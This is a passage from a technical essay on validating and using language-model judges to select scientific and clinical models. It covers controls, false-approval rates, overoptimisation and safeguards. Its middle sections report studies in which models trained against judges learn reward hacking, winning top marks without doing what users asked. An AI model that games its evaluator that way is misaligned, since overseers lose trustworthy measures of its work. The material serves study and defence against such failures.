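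*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that a feature may score badly because it is unclear or because the language model described it poorly. The paper's metrics don't use a written description, and it compares their results with human evaluations. *CE-Bench* (2025) tested 36 autoencoders with a contrastive method, and its results on which designs were most interpretable largely matched SAEBench's. That match doesn't answer Heap and colleagues' objection, because two metrics can give the same results on every trained autoencoder and still both give high scores to an untrained network.

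A description can also pass the usual test and be wrong about what the feature does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, whose judge matched descriptions to texts, give the example of a feature that activates on sentences about business competition. When they amplified it, the model wrote about war. The feature seems to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which nobody could tell from the activating sentences. For one set of features in Gemma 2, the judge chose the right text 49 per cent of the time using descriptions based on activating passages and 57 per cent using descriptions based on the words that the feature promotes, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. So if a description makes a claim about effects, the builder needs a control description that claims a false effect.

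### Translating the explanation back into a formula

For equations, code can catch many false explanations before they reach a judge. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, use one language model to explain a formula in English and another to turn the explanation back into a formula. A program then compares the recovered formula $\hat f$ with the original f on 200 inputs. The explanation passes if

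$$\max_x |\hat f(x) - f(x)| \le 0.02\,\sigma_y$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. If it fails, the first language model writes a more detailed explanation, up to a fifth level that goes through every term.

Suppose a formula contains the term 0.5 × NAD × spermidine, and a mixture has NAD at 0.8, spermidine at 0.7 and folinic acid at 0.3. The term adds 0.28. If the explanation credits folinic acid instead of NAD, the recovered term adds only 0.105, so the program can detect the error without any biochemistry. But the builder must supply the true names, because a formula and an explanation that share the same false names will match.

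Of 250 runs on PySR formulas from five datasets, 84 per cent ended with an explanation that passed. The rate was lowest, at 62 per cent, for the dataset with the longest formulas on average. Explanations for a set of trigonometric data passed 90 per cent of the time, although the formulas accounted for only 12 to 30 per cent of the variation. Mayrhuber and colleagues see this as a virtue, since users learn what the model computes. It also means that a pass is not evidence that the model is good.

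Most of the successful explanations needed only the second level of detail, where the instructions are to give each term and the direction of its effect. Directions alone can't determine a coefficient to within a few per cent, so these explanations probably included the numbers, and some may have been little more than the formula in words. Such an explanation easily passes the check without helping a reader, so the check complements a test of readability but can't replace one.

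A failure isn't conclusive either. Both roles used the same small model, Llama 3 8B. On four of the five datasets, results varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between different formulas. A builder should try the translation several times, preferably with a stronger model, before rejecting an explanation. Mayrhuber and colleagues also told the translating model how large its error was before a second attempt. It is safer to omit that hint, because it reveals something about the original formula that the explanation may not contain.

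### How many controls, and when to reject the judge

A builder can start with candidate models that experts have accepted and make a wrong copy of each, for example by swapping two variables or reversing a well-established effect. The names in the copy should still be accurate, and its explanation should be as polished as the original's. Someone who knows the subject, or a program where possible, must confirm that the copy is wrong, because swapping two similar reagents, for example, may leave it correct. The judge then scores each original and each copy separately, in random order.

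The main figure to report is the false-approval rate, the share of wrong copies that score above the threshold for selection. It needs a margin of error, since a judge may do well on a small set by luck. The upper limits below are one-sided 95 per cent limits:

| Wrong copies approved | False-approval rate | Could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 10% |
| 0 of 60 | 0% | 5% |
| 3 of 60 | 5% | 12% |
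| 4 of 100 | 4% | 9% |
| 0 of 120 | 0% | 2.5% |

The builder should also report how many originals the judge approves, because a judge that rejects everything has a false-approval rate of zero. Together, the two rates determine how high a false-approval rate is tolerable. If b is the share of ordinary candidates that are wrong, g the share of good ones that the judge approves, and t the largest share of wrong models that the builder will accept among those approved, the false-approval rate must not exceed

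$$f_{\max} = \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{1-b}{b}\cdot g$$

Suppose the judge approves 90 per cent of good candidates, and the builder will accept one wrong model in every ten approved. If half the candidates are wrong, the judge can approve at most 10 per cent of the wrong ones, and a judge that approves 4 of 100 wrong copies meets that limit. If four in five are wrong, which is quite possible in a large search, the limit drops to 2.5 per cent, and the judge would need to reject every one of about 120 wrong copies. The builder rarely knows what share of candidates are wrong, so it makes sense to use a pessimistic estimate from the experts' ratings.

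Each kind of error needs its own approval rate. A judge that catches all 50 swapped variables but approves all 10 reversed effects has a pooled approval rate of 17 per cent, which hides its failure to catch any reversed effects. A hundred altered copies for each kind of error is a reasonable target, since code can make most of them and the judge is cheap to run. Most of the effort goes into confirming that the copies are wrong.

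If the upper limit for any kind of error exceeds $f_{\max}$, the builder should reject the judge for that criterion unless code can catch the error first. The same applies if wrong copies often score as high as their originals, even when both fall below the threshold, because a weighted sum would still use those scores. A judge that fails on plausibility may still be usable for readability, where Rezaei and Krishnan's permuted corrections were supposed to score well. The builder should test with new copies after any change to the rubric or the judge. Real errors may be subtler than the planted ones, so the true false-approval rate could be higher than the measured one.

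## What changes when a search optimises the score

A judge can agree with experts on a random sample, reject nearly every control item and still be wrong about the candidate that scores highest in a search. That candidate's score usually reflects error as well as quality, because a candidate that the judge happens to overrate is more likely to come first. The judge therefore overrates winners on average, even if its errors cancel out over all the candidates.

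### Why judges overrate the winners

Let a candidate's utility be its total worth to its users, counting fit, simplicity and the subjective criteria together, and suppose that

$$\text{score} = \text{utility} + \text{error}$$

Utility and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a check on random candidates, the error would average zero and the correlation between score and utility would be 0.71, which most builders would accept.

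Now a search generates 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score:

1. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the best score is about 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55.
3. Utility and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The winner's expected utility is about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error.

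A perfect judge would have found a candidate with a utility of 2.51. The third step is a special case of a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give for a candidate with score s. When both averages are zero, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{utility} \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{utility})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{utility}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

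A builder who adds the judge's score to a measure of fit should first multiply the score by this fraction, which is one half in the example.

The result also has a simple general form. If r is the correlation between score and utility, and m(n) is the average highest value of n standard normal draws, the winner's expected utility is r × m(n):

| Candidates | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.71 | r = 0.9 | Perfect judge |
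|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.09 | 1.38 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 2.26 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.29 | 2.92 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 2.72 | 3.47 | 3.85 |

When a good judge (r = 0.9) chooses among 10 candidates, the winner's average utility is 1.38, compared with 1.16 when a poor judge (r = 0.3) chooses among 10,000. Here r is the correlation between the judge's score and utility. The winner's score exceeds its utility by an average of m(n) × (1/r − r), where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For 100 candidates, this gap is 0.53 with the good judge and 7.6 with the poor one.

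The r in this formula has to be measured among candidates that compete with each other. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, but much of that came from prompts where all four answers were good or all were bad. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Picking the top-scoring answer gave 21 per cent of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have given, not far from the 27 per cent the formula predicts. A builder who validates a judge on candidates pooled from many datasets can overestimate r in the same way.

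*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits scoring error into noise and bias. Averaging repeated scores reduces the noise but not the bias. If the error in the example is half noise and half bias, averaging five runs raises the winner's expected utility from 1.77 to 1.98, and no number of runs can raise it above 2.05.

### When more search stops helping

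With normal errors, more candidates always help, if only a little. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with some other errors the benefit disappears. As the search demands ever higher scores, the expected utility of the candidates that reach them falls back to the average for all candidates. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem has four conditions:

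- Utility and error are independent.
- Utility has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. Roughly, if two errors add up to something huge, it is nearly always because one of them is huge by itself.
- Very high utilities are much rarer than very large errors. Formally, for some p > 1, the ratio $t^p \Pr(\text{utility} > t) / \Pr(\text{error} > t)$ goes to zero as t grows.

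A very high score most likely comes from good quality combined with a fairly large error when errors are normally distributed, but from one enormous error when they are heavy-tailed. An enormous error can happen to a candidate of any quality.

Suppose a judge scores 999 of every 1,000 candidates perfectly but adds an error of between 10 and 10,000 to the remaining one. Utility still follows a standard normal distribution.

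| Candidates | Chance that at least one is misjudged | Winner's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

With 10,000 candidates, the search does no better than picking a candidate at random. Experts who checked this judge on 100 random candidates would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no errors.

It isn't clear how often real judges behave like this. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, and the scores looked light-tailed. A judge that scores from 0 to 10 can't make an unlimited error, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophe, but it doesn't prevent all the harm. If scores in the example are capped at 3, a large search ends with many candidates tied at the top, and about 43 per cent of them are misjudged. A random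 pick from these has an expected utility of about 1.9, and further search doesn't improve it.

Independence is the condition least likely to hold, and without it even light-tailed errors can make further search useless. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the judge is exact about very good and very bad candidates, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for middling ones, with utilities between −1 and 1. Almost all the highest scores then go to middling candidates, so no amount of search can lift the expected utility above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it works out at 1, because the better middling candidates need a smaller error to reach a given score.)

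### What experiments have measured

Gao and colleagues measured the effect by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human raters. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences and then picked the best of n answers. As n grew, the large model's rating of the winners first rose and then fell. It followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

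where d measures how far picking the best of n shifts the output away from ordinary output (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The constants α and β depend on the small model's size and training data. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for n up to 60,000.

The peak is at d = α/2β. If a search reaches it at 100 candidates, continuing to 10,000 loses about a quarter of the gain. Normally distributed errors alone cannot produce a decline, so Gao and colleagues conclude that something else also contributed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on quality.

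More recent experiments have used language-model judges to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This puts more pressure on the score than picking from a fixed list does, and is probably closer to an evolutionary search that builds each generation from the highest-scoring candidates in the last.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models on school maths problems, using rewards from judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, while the judges accepted more and more solutions. In the worst case, a judge with a billion parameters came to accept every solution, while accuracy fell from 33 to 2 per cent. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct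 answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The smaller model made no detectable gain even then, so the judge wasn't the only obstacle. More accurate judges approved fewer wrong solutions by the end of training (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14).

In Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues' *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges scored medical and scientific answers against a rubric, and a panel of three frontier models checked their verdicts. The weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, had agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria before training. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the criteria that this judge had newly marked as met, and by the end it rejected 65 per cent. With a stronger judge, which had agreed with the panel 92 per cent of the time, the rejection rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

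The rubric was incomplete, so the stronger judge didn't solve the problem. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86 per cent of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78 per cent when it didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight was for including something, and under 9 per cent was for avoiding something. A similar rubric for equations could favour formulas with a term for every effect that a specialist might mention, unless it also marked down terms that the data don't support.

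High agreement on a fixed test set does little to stop models from learning to exploit a judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to imitate a larger one. A judge with 14 billion parameters reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 with the larger judge, but models trained against it still got top marks from it and poor marks from the larger judge. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to do better, since the larger judge also gave high marks to the models trained against them. But when the researchers read one such model's answers, they found that it had learned to get high marks from judges without doing what users asked. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, preferred this model's creative writing to that of a much stronger model about 90 per cent of the time.

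### When one family proposes and judges

When a judge scores candidates from its own model family, as in Lee and colleagues' kernel search, a small preference for that family affects the winners more than the average candidate. In the first example, suppose 50 candidates come from the judge's family and 50 equally good ones come from elsewhere, and the judge adds half a point to its own family's scores. The added half point equals half a standard deviation of utility, but it raises the family's share of the winners from half to about 70 per cent. If all the candidates come from the judge's family, the preference puts no rival at a disadvantage, but the mistakes that the proposer and the judge share remain.

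Using a judge from a different family removes the advantage of a familiar style and some of the shared mistakes. It doesn't stop a search from finding the new judge's own errors. Wang's experiment included three judges of similar size, all scoring the smaller Qwen model's solutions:

| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | After 100 to 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 16% | 47% |
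| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

The judge from the model's own family stayed the most reliable under optimisation. It was also the most accurate at the start, which probably mattered more than its family. The comparison covers only one small model, but it gives no reason to choose a less accurate judge just because it comes from a different family.

Separation also doesn't help when judges from different companies make the same mistakes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. On new questions, a Llama model trained with this judge refused to name 98 per cent of the former capitals it had known. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate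 didn't reveal the loss. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three judges from other laboratories also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time. Training with a majority vote of five judges did almost as much damage.

In a search for equations, a proposer that learns from the scores might similarly stop proposing a whole class of valid laws because the judges gave a few examples low scores. Checking the top-scoring equations wouldn't reveal this, since the missing laws wouldn't be among them.

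### Safeguards and what they cost

**Expert review of the winners.** Experts can establish r from a random sample, but they have to review the winners to measure how large the judge's errors are among the highest scores. Their review can also improve the choice. In the first example, if an expert reads the ten highest-scoring candidates out of 100 and correctly picks the best, its expected utility is about 2.4, compared with 1.77 for the judge's own pick and 2.51 for a perfect judge. Real experts are less reliable, so the gain would be smaller. This takes ten expert readings per search, plus a few more if the expert also looks for the judge's blind spots by reading low-scoring candidates that fit well.

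Expert ratings stop being an independent check once the builder has used them to adjust the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge's prompt tuned on ten cases ended up matching those cases and not human judgment in general. It also reports that an agent that improved itself against a judge raised its score from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent without becoming correspondingly more precise. Each new top-scoring candidate from a search therefore needs new expert ratings.

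A builder can check the winners with a second judge or with tests kept hidden from the search. If the second judge's errors are independent of the first's, its average score for the winners is an unbiased estimate of their utility, 1.77 in the example. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues measured for three frontier judges, the second judge's average is 2.77, and it misses more than half of the overstatement. Tests with computed answers avoid this problem, but they can't establish plausibility. In Singh and colleagues' search, hidden tests of this kind exposed the models with memorised answers. Hidden checks require extra calls and some discipline, because they become less hidden each time the builder changes the search in response to their results.

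**A cap on the number of candidates.** The price is the good candidates that the search never reaches. With normal errors and r = 0.71, stopping at 100 instead of 10,000 gives up 0.95 of expected utility, while in the example with rare, enormous errors it saves 2.27. A theorem in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias's *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) offers a rough guide for judges trained on pairwise comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and p the share of possible items that are relevant to the task at hand, the gain from selection is at most

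$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of utility and K is Gao and colleagues' d². Once K exceeds the second term, more candidates can't raise this limit. For 300 comparisons, that happens at about 1,600 candidates if p is 1, and at about 170 if p is 0.1. The useful number of candidates therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain followed the predicted pattern closely. A judge that only follows a prompt has no M of its own, so for such a judge the numbers are at most an analogy.

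**Stopping when the held-out score stops rising.** The time to stop is when the search score is still climbing but the held-out score has levelled off or begun to fall. The search score alone doesn't show when this happens. In all of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training judge's score peaked at or near the end, but under the weak judge, performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A gap between the two scores is not enough reason to stop, because with normal errors it widens from the first few candidates even while the winners keep getting better. Held-out checks need to be regular and large enough to detect a change. With 200 test problems, as in Wang's experiment, the standard error was more than 3 percentage points, so a single bad reading could easily end a search too early.

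**Changing the rubric during the search.** *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at every training step so that the model can't rely on the same criteria each time. Dropping 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria worked best, and it raised the scores a stronger judge gave the model by up to 3 per cent on one benchmark and 7 per cent on another. The method takes little compute, but scores from different rounds are based on different criteria, so the builder has to rescore the finalists with the full rubric.

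## Deciding which choices the judge may make

A judge that isn't good enough to pick the winning model may still be good enough for a smaller job. The table lists five roles, starting with the one where least depends on the judge:

| Role | Error it risks | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing tests that data or code then decide | Nobody tests for a flaw that the judge didn't think of | It finds planted flaws and raises few false alarms on sound models |
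| Vetoing absurd candidates | A correct but unfamiliar candidate disappears | It rejects few candidates that experts accept, including odd-looking ones |
| Screening a long list for people to read | Good candidates never reach the readers | It ranks competing candidates much as experts do, and experts have sampled its rejections |
| Breaking ties between candidates that fit about equally well | Order, wording or a familiar form decides | It agrees with experts on close calls, and its choice survives swaps and rewording |
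| Choosing the winner | The search finds the judge's own errors | All of the above, a low false-approval rate for each kind of error, and expert review of earlier winners |

Wrong vetoes do little harm if they are random. If utility is normally distributed, the best of 100 candidates averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and if the judge vetoes ten at random, the best of the remaining 90 averages 2.47. But a judge's vetoes probably follow a pattern. A judge that rejects every law of an unfamiliar form, for example, will remove the best law whenever its form is unfamiliar.

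Screening removes more candidates, and its mistakes are harder to see. Suppose a judge cuts 1,000 candidates to 100. If an expert reads 30 of the 900 rejected candidates, picked at random, and finds none worth keeping, up to about 86 of the 900 could still be good (the 95 per cent upper confidence limit). The study of interview excerpts nevertheless recommended using judges for screening, and people can still catch the bad candidates that get through.

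When two laws fit about equally well but imply different mechanisms, a judge that breaks the tie decides the scientific conclusion, even though its choice barely affects the fit. Reporting both laws, or making the measurement that would separate them, is often better.

### Proposing tests: CriticAL

BoxLM, the system that wrote the falcon model, has a language model criticise statistical models in ordinary English. Such criticism can be wrong, and nothing in BoxLM tests it directly. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, have the language model write tests instead:

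1. GPT-4 Turbo reads a description of the dataset and the code of the statistical model. It writes several test statistics, which are short Python functions that each reduce a dataset to one number.
2. A program simulates datasets from the fitted model, then computes each statistic on the simulated data and on the real data.
3. The p-value is the share of the m simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one:

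$$p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[T(\text{simulated}_i) \ge T(\text{real})\right]$$

4. The program corrects the p-values for the number of tests and discards every criticism that isn't significant.
5. The language model explains the remaining discrepancies in English for whoever revises the model.

Without the Bonferroni correction in step 4, 24 independent tests of a sound model, each with a 5 per cent threshold, would raise at least one false alarm 71 per cent of the time. The correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a test raises an alarm only if its p-value is about 0.002 or less. The program must simulate at least 480 datasets to measure a p-value that small.

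One experiment tested CriticAL on synthetic radon readings that depended on the floor of the house and on uranium in the ground. The data also included two irrelevant variables, county and soil, and the model CriticAL had to criticize used only uranium. Of CriticAL's 20 criticisms, five were significant. Four correctly identified the missing floor variable, and the fifth identified the model's error in the range of readings. An ordinary language-model critic, which saw the data and the predictions, gave such general advice that the revised models often included every available variable.

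The researchers also tested CriticAL on 120 artificial datasets, some paired with the model that had generated them and some with a model that lacked an important feature. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. At every false-alarm rate, CriticAL found more of the real flaws than a fixed pair of tests of the mean and variance. For data with heavy tails, for example, it proposed measuring kurtosis, which is sensitive to extreme values.

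A language model used CriticAL's criticisms to revise models that experts had written for real datasets. On 82 per cent of the datasets, the revised model predicted better than the original by more than two standard errors. This comparison favours the revised models, because the researchers kept the best of several revisions. Comparing CriticAL with a critic that read only the model's code is fairer. CriticAL beat that critic by the same margin on 53 per cent of datasets and lost to it on 29 per cent.

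Three PhD students with expertise in statistics compared CriticAL's criticisms with the ordinary critic's for ten models, without knowing which was which. Li and colleagues mainly used these ratings to check two language-model judges. Both judges agreed with the students every time on transparency, while on usefulness in revising a model, one agreed 80 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. The judges then preferred CriticAL's criticisms about 97 per cent of the time for transparency and 76 per cent for usefulness. Ten models are too few to establish the judges' accuracy, but the main results don't depend on the judges.

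CriticAL's language model isn't given the data or the predictions, so it can miss obvious problems. On a dataset about mesquite bushes, it gave no good advice on a model that could predict negative values for a quantity that is never negative. A statistically significant result also doesn't mean that a flaw is important, because with enough data even a trivial misfit becomes significant.

These tests compare a model with data, so they can't establish plausibility. But a judge could propose domain checks for code to apply, like those on the slopes and units of the microscopy laws. A specialist should approve each check first, because code will apply a bad check as strictly as a good one.

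### Vetoing candidates: AgentScore

Doctors often assess risk with short checklists. CURB-65, for pneumonia, gives one point for each of five findings, such as new confusion or a breathing rate of at least 30 per minute, and recommends hospital care at three points. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, present AgentScore, which builds such checklists from patient data. GPT-5 has several separate jobs in it:

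1. It proposes rules of a few permitted kinds, such as thresholds, ratios and changes over time. It sees the names of the variables and summary statistics, but no patient records.
2. A program tests each rule on the data. The rule by itself must have an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of at least 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5. It must also not pick out nearly the same patients as a rule already kept.
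3. In a separate call, the language model decides whether each surviving rule makes clinical sense. It can only accept or reject the rule, not rewrite or rank it.
4. The language model suggests combinations of up to six rules. The program scores each combination on validation data, keeps the best and sets the number of points that counts as high risk.

Because the data test comes first, a rule that the plausibility filter wrongly accepts at least predicts the outcome. Wrongly rejecting a rule is more serious because it removes a predictive rule, and nobody looking at the finished checklist would notice.

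On eight tasks from American hospital data, AgentScore had an average AUROC of 0.71. FasterRisk, a program that learns small whole-number scores, reached 0.68, and a method that builds checklists from a fixed set of rules reached 0.62. Logistic regression and decision trees did slightly better than AgentScore, at 0.72 and 0.73, but are harder to use at the bedside. AgentScore also beat established clinical scores on patients from another hospital and another country, though for deaths from cystic fibrosis its AUROC was only about 0.60.

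When the researchers replaced the whole process with a single unconstrained language model, the average fell to 0.59. So the checks against data and the feedback they provide account for much of the performance. None of the four ablations removes only the plausibility filter, so its own contribution is unknown.

Eighteen clinicians from six countries compared four of AgentScore's checklists with scores from FasterRisk, and were told to assume that both predicted equally well. They judged AgentScore's checklist closer to the reasoning in clinical guidelines in 85 per cent of the comparisons, easier to use at the bedside in 71 per cent, and preferable for deployment in 81 per cent. Overall, 12 clinicians preferred AgentScore's style, one preferred FasterRisk's and five had no preference.

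These ratings support short checklists in which every item counts for one point. They aren't evidence that the filter works, because the clinicians saw only finished checklists, not the rejected rules. The two products may also have differed more than necessary. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues limited FasterRisk to weights of −1, 0 and +1 in the accuracy tests. But the clinicians complained about weights such as +3 and +5, so they seem to have seen a different version.

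A filter that reads one rule at a time also can't judge the whole checklist. AgentScore's checklist for cystic fibrosis gives one point if lung function is at most 50 per cent of the predicted value and another if it is at most 30 per cent. Two points count as high risk, so anyone at or below 30 per cent is classed as high-risk on lung function alone. The checklist therefore counts lung function twice, which may be sensible, but a specialist should decide whether to allow it.

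### Escalating the uncertain cases

A judge may be reliable on easy cases and poor on hard ones. The builder can then let it decide when it is confident and pass the other cases to people. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a method that guarantees a chosen level of agreement on the cases the judge decides. If λ is the confidence threshold, the guarantee is

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

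where α is the largest share of disagreements that the builder will tolerate. The guarantee itself fails with a probability of at most δ, because the calibration data could be unrepresentative by chance.

The method sets the confidence threshold λ using cases that people have already judged. It starts with a very strict threshold, counts how often the judge disagrees with people on verdicts above it, and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the threshold step by step as long as this limit stays below α. With α and δ both at 0.1, the judge needs at least 22 confident verdicts with no disagreements, or 52 with two. A hundred expert ratings may be enough, but only if the judge rarely disagrees with the experts when it is confident.

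The measure of confidence determines how many cases the judge can decide. When GPT-4 Turbo compared chatbot answers, its stated confidence was off by an average of 21.5 percentage points, mostly because it was too high. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the model five times, each time with five example choices from a different person, and averaged the results, which reduced the error to 9.5 points.

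The full system starts with a small model, passes uncertain cases to a larger one, and gives no verdict if even the largest model's confidence is too low. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78 per cent of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 85 per cent agreement, the system decided 63 per cent of the cases and met the target in 91 per cent of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's answer whenever it gave that answer a probability of at least 0.85 met the target in 0.1 per cent of splits.

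The builder has to add a step that sends the undecided cases to people. At that rate, people would receive 368 of every 1,000 cases, and these would be the harder ones. In a related test, individual people agreed with the majority on 82 per cent of the cases the system declined and 90 per cent of those it decided. One expert per case may therefore be too few.

The guarantee also assumes that the calibration cases are a random sample of the kind of cases the judge will face. It still held under a moderate change, when the calibration answers and the new answers came from different chatbots. A search that optimises the judge's score changes the cases much more, so a threshold calibrated on ordinary candidates gives no guarantee about the candidates that the search selects.

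Agreement can also be high on average but poor for one kind of verdict. The judge in the 100-candidate example is right in 85 per cent of its acceptances but only 47 per cent of its rejections. A builder should therefore calibrate acceptances and rejections separately, and might let this judge accept some candidates on its own but send every rejection to an expert.

### Correcting an average with a few expert labels

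Sometimes the builder needs only the share of a search's output that experts would accept, not a verdict on each candidate. This share helps set the tolerable false-approval rate, for example. Experts can label a small sample and the judge can label everything, but the judge's average is biased.

Prediction-powered inference combines the two. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) recounts, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and a tuned version in 2024. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, work out the formulas for yes-or-no verdicts. The estimate is

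$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{new}} - \hat{p}_{\text{labelled}})$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the share that the experts accept in their sample, $\hat{p}_{\text{labelled}}$ is the share that the judge accepts in the same sample, and $\hat{p}_{\text{new}}$ is the share it accepts among the unlabelled candidates. The weight λ (unrelated to the confidence threshold) is 1 in the original method. Setting it to 0 ignores the judge.

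In the 100-candidate example, the experts accept 80 per cent and the judge accepts 85 per cent. Suppose the judge then reads 1,000 unlabelled candidates and accepts 83 per cent. The judge was 5 points too generous on the labelled sample, so the corrected estimate is 0.83 − 0.05 = 0.78. Its variance is

$$\frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{1000} + \frac{0.21 - 0.05^2}{100} \approx 0.0022$$

The first term is the uncertainty in the judge's average. The second is the uncertainty in the correction, and 0.21 is the share of labelled candidates on which the judge and the experts disagree. The standard error is the square root, 0.047. The alternatives compare as follows:

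| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | 0.83 | 0.012, but biased |
| Expert labels alone | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| Correction from the judge's two error rates (Rogan–Gladen) | 0.72 | about 0.15 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0.78 | 0.047 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.039 |

Adding 1,000 verdicts from this judge at full weight makes the estimate *less* precise than the expert labels alone. The best weight, 0.29, gives the same precision as about 108 expert labels without a judge, so the 1,000 verdicts save the experts about eight readings. More verdicts would hardly help. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', m the number of expert labels and n the number of unlabelled candidates, the m labels become worth

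$$\frac{m}{1 - \rho^2\,\frac{n}{n+m}}$$

Here the correlation ρ is only 0.28. A judge with a correlation of 0.8 would make the same 100 labels as informative as about 239. The Rogan–Gladen correction, an older method from medical testing, does far worse here because it divides by a number close to zero when a judge barely distinguishes good candidates from bad. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

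The experts must label a random sample of the candidates. If they label only the close calls or the winners, the correction applies to those candidates and not to the full list. Some newer versions of the method can let earlier results guide which candidates the experts label, but the formulas above can't. The method corrects only the average, so it can't show which candidate to choose.

### Costs, responsibility and records

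How much evidence to require before letting the judge make a choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the judge is wrong in 15 per cent of cases and an expert in 5 per cent, and the expert charges $100 per case. Paying the expert is worthwhile if a wrong choice costs more than $100 / (0.15 − 0.05) = $1,000. A wrong law in the microscopy experiment might waste a round of five pulses, which is easy to put right. A wrong clinical checklist could harm patients for years before anyone noticed, so the same judge could be acceptable for the microscopy experiment but not for the checklist.

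Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues describe their checklists as research artifacts not intended for clinical use. They warn that deploying them without expert review, external validation and regulatory oversight could cause harm. The 18 clinicians also valued external validation. Their average trust in an AI-generated score was 2.7 on a five-point scale, but it rose to 4.4 when the question specified validation on 50,000 patients from outside the original data.

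A language model can't compensate anyone for a bad choice or be held to account for it, so a named person should approve each selection that matters. This person needs enough time and knowledge to refuse. The people who set up the judge are responsible too. If the voltage-only law in the microscopy experiment had turned out to be correct, its low score would have been a mistake caused by the cap in the rubric, not by Gemini.

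Finding the source requires a record, which should include:

- the judge's exact version and settings, since a provider may change or withdraw a model that still has the same name
- the full prompt and rubric, and the text or plot of each candidate as the judge received it
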